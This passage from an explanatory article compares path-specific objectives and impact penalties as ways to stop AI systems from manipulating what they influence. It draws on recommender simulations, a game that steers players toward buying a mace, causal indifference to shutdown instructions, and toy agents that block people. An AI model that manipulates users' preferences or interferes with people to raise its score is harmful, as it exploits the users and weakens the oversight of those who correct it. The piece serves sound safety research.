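| Narrow route is available | takes the long way | takes the narrow route, person falls in |

The penalised agent blocks the person because letting them leave gives at most 10 − 12 = −2, while blocking them gives 1. An inaction baseline would prevent this if the agent's model predicted that the person would leave. On the narrow route, the person's fall contributes nothing to the reward, so the path-specific objective does not discourage it.

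### Recommending without exploiting new tastes

In 2020, Carey and colleagues proposed an early version of the method for recommender systems. It would reward the system for the clicks a model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of the clicks the system actually gets. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Armstrong and Gorman criticise this design, but a comment on their post describes a case where it helps.

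A recommender picks five posts, and the user sees each one only after clicking on the one before. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post. She has a 40% chance of clicking on her first panda post, but if she reads it, she will click on every panda post that follows.

| Posts | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with her original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

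A system that maximises actual clicks shows the user pandas. If its objective instead counts the clicks she would make with her original opinions, it shows her cats, because changing her taste would not raise its score.

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had published in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users become slightly more interested in whatever the recommender shows them.

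Twenty recommenders learned side by side for 2,000 steps. Every 10 steps, copies of the best replaced the worst, which favoured systems whose users had become easier to predict. The researchers instead based the selection score on the clicks each system would have earned if users' preferences had followed their baseline course. They did not hold loyalty to its baseline in the same way, because they saw nothing wrong with earning it through good service.

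They set the baseline in three ways:

- **Policy baseline:** the program simulates how preferences would develop under a recommender that picks articles at random.
- **State baseline:** the program applies a simple rule, that each type of user comes to like its favourite topic slightly more at every step.
- **Fixed state:** preferences stay as they were at the start.

The researchers consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A state baseline requires only knowledge of how the variable usually develops, and a fixed state is reasonable if the variable changes little. With any of these baselines, the control incentive returns if the baseline value depends on the action being scored.

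Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The drift was small in every condition, with the cosine distance between initial and current preferences (0 for no change, 1 for nothing in common) staying at or below about 0.06.

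Preferences also drifted under a recommender that chose at random. Users in this simulation come to like whatever they see more of, so any feed changes their preferences. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing the same topics. The path-specific objective removed the advantage systems gained from drift, but it couldn't remove the drift caused by accurate recommendations.

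Krueger and colleagues had tried another remedy, moving recommenders between groups of users so that each recommender was less likely to benefit from the changes it caused. In the 2022 runs, this reduced drift at first, mainly by slowing learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

### When unintended influence does harm

A path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to influence the variable, so it is safe only if any influence the agent has anyway is seldom harmful. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but could be used as a mallet without opening.

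Stability is hard to establish because no amount of testing covers every way an agent might behave, and a single example of harmless-looking behaviour with a bad outcome disproves it. The researchers consider it plausible for a well-isolated program, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand pressure from many sides, such as political views. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt the political example, since seven weeks of an algorithmic feed shifted people's opinions, but it doesn't show whether a feed with no incentive to shift opinions would have had the same effect.

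The condition can also fail systematically. Suppose the articles that most interest a user, given her present views, also radicalise her. A path-specific recommender shows them because they suit those views, and she becomes more extreme, just as she would if that were the aim. Carroll and colleagues (2024) count an objective as creating an incentive for influence if successfully optimising it changes people's preferences, even when the agent is not "intentionally" trying to change them. By that standard, a path-specific objective can leave much of the incentive in place.

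An impact penalty is the better choice when the system should also counter changes caused by others, because it applies to a change whatever the cause. Carey gives the example of political content creators who draw users towards extremism. If the designers want the recommender to defend users by suppressing that content, they have to give it an incentive to preserve users' opinions, which a path-specific objective would not provide.

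Indifference also removes reasons for helpful influence. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, discusses causal indifference, a special case of a path-specific objective in which the protected variable is a person's instruction to shut down. The agent prepares for the instruction either to come or not to come, but ignores its own influence on whether it does. It therefore has a reason to be ready to obey but no reason to manipulate the person. However, Carey's thesis points out that the agent also has no incentive to keep the person properly informed, so the person may not know when to give the instruction.

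### When another variable stands in for the protected one

Armstrong and Gorman show how the method can fail even if the designers draw the causal graph correctly. In their example, a mobile game's program chooses an opponent for each new player, and the game earns money if the player then buys a weapon. A flashy mace costs more than a sword, but the two are equally good, and the player knows at the start that they are equally good. If the player loses to someone with a mace, they conclude that the mace is better and buy one. The designers therefore have the program predict purchases from the player's original ranking of the weapons.

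Watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use that opponent's weapon.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | sword | equal | sword |
| Mace | mace | mace is better | mace |
| Mace, in the imagined world | mace | equal | never observed |

Two rules fit all of the program's data. Under the first, players choose by ranking and buy the cheaper weapon if the two are equal, so the imagined player buys a sword and the program gains nothing by using the mace opponent. Under the second, players buy the weapon they know how to use, so the imagined player buys a mace and the program manipulates players exactly as it did before.

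More data helps only if the third case sometimes actually occurs, and even then the data on it may come from unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger but buys the mace for its looks. The program could treat every player like that artist. The problem would disappear if the expensive weapon were another sword, because players would learn the same skill from either opponent.

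A penalty on changes to the ranking would avoid this difficulty because it would use the player's actual rankings before and after the match, whereas the path-specific score depends on a purchase that nobody makes.

In the comments, Armstrong called this more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

### Estimating effects that nobody can observe

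Path-specific effects that extend over more than one step generally can't be measured by experiment. Suppose a recommendation makes a user stay longer on a site, and the longer visit both earns more reward and changes her preferences. Scoring the recommendation requires combining the reward from the long visit with the preferences she would have had after a short one. No experiment can produce this combination, because the same visit can't be both long and short. Farquhar and colleagues apply a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to show that this problem arises in their general model.

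As with the inaction baseline, a simulator can replay the same random events. Outside a simulator, designers need extra assumptions, such as those in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 model of how users choose. Carey and colleagues suggested training the click predictor on only one post per user, so that it can't learn the effect of earlier posts. The commenter who gave the cats and pandas example accepts that this could work, but warns that it would leave little training data and might make recommendations much worse. An impact penalty has a similar problem unless it compares only probability distributions.

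If the model behind the baseline did not predict that the user's friend would interest her in astronomy, a penalised recommender could gain by preventing that interest. A path-specific recommender gains nothing by preventing it, because it scores its videos as if her tastes had not changed. However, it will still recommend cooking for as long as the baseline is out of date, and it may stifle her interest in astronomy by accident.

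Designers also have to draw the causal graph, estimate variables they can't observe directly, such as beliefs, and decide which variables to protect. Farquhar and colleagues call choosing what to protect a complicated ethical decision. Later work that builds on the method, including Carey and Everitt's, is mostly theoretical, and no known experiment has tested the method on real users.

### Using both methods together

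Designers could add a penalty to a path-specific objective to cover side effects as well:

U(a, Z(ā)) − λ × d(Z(a), Z(ā))

The penalty brings back the control incentive because the agent gains by keeping the variable near its baseline, even though it still can't gain by exploiting the variable.

In the ice-cream example, the combination makes λ easier to choose. If the narrow route is available, a penalty alone has to exceed 9 to stop the agent from pushing the person and taking the short way. With the combined objective, pushing the person earns nothing, so λ only has to exceed 1, the extra reward for taking the narrow route instead of the long way. This is true even if the ice cream is worth 100.

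But combining the methods makes interference worse. Suppose the narrow route is closed, the person is about to walk away, and the baseline is their starting position. With λ = 2 and a penalty alone, the agent lets them go, because the open path gives it 10 − 2 = 8 and blocking them gives 1. With the combined objective, the agent gets no credit for the open path. Letting the person leave then gives 1 − 2 = −1, while blocking them still gives 1, so the agent blocks them, as it would for any λ above zero. Designers who combine the methods therefore depend even more on a baseline that includes the changes other people would make. No known experiment has tested the combination.
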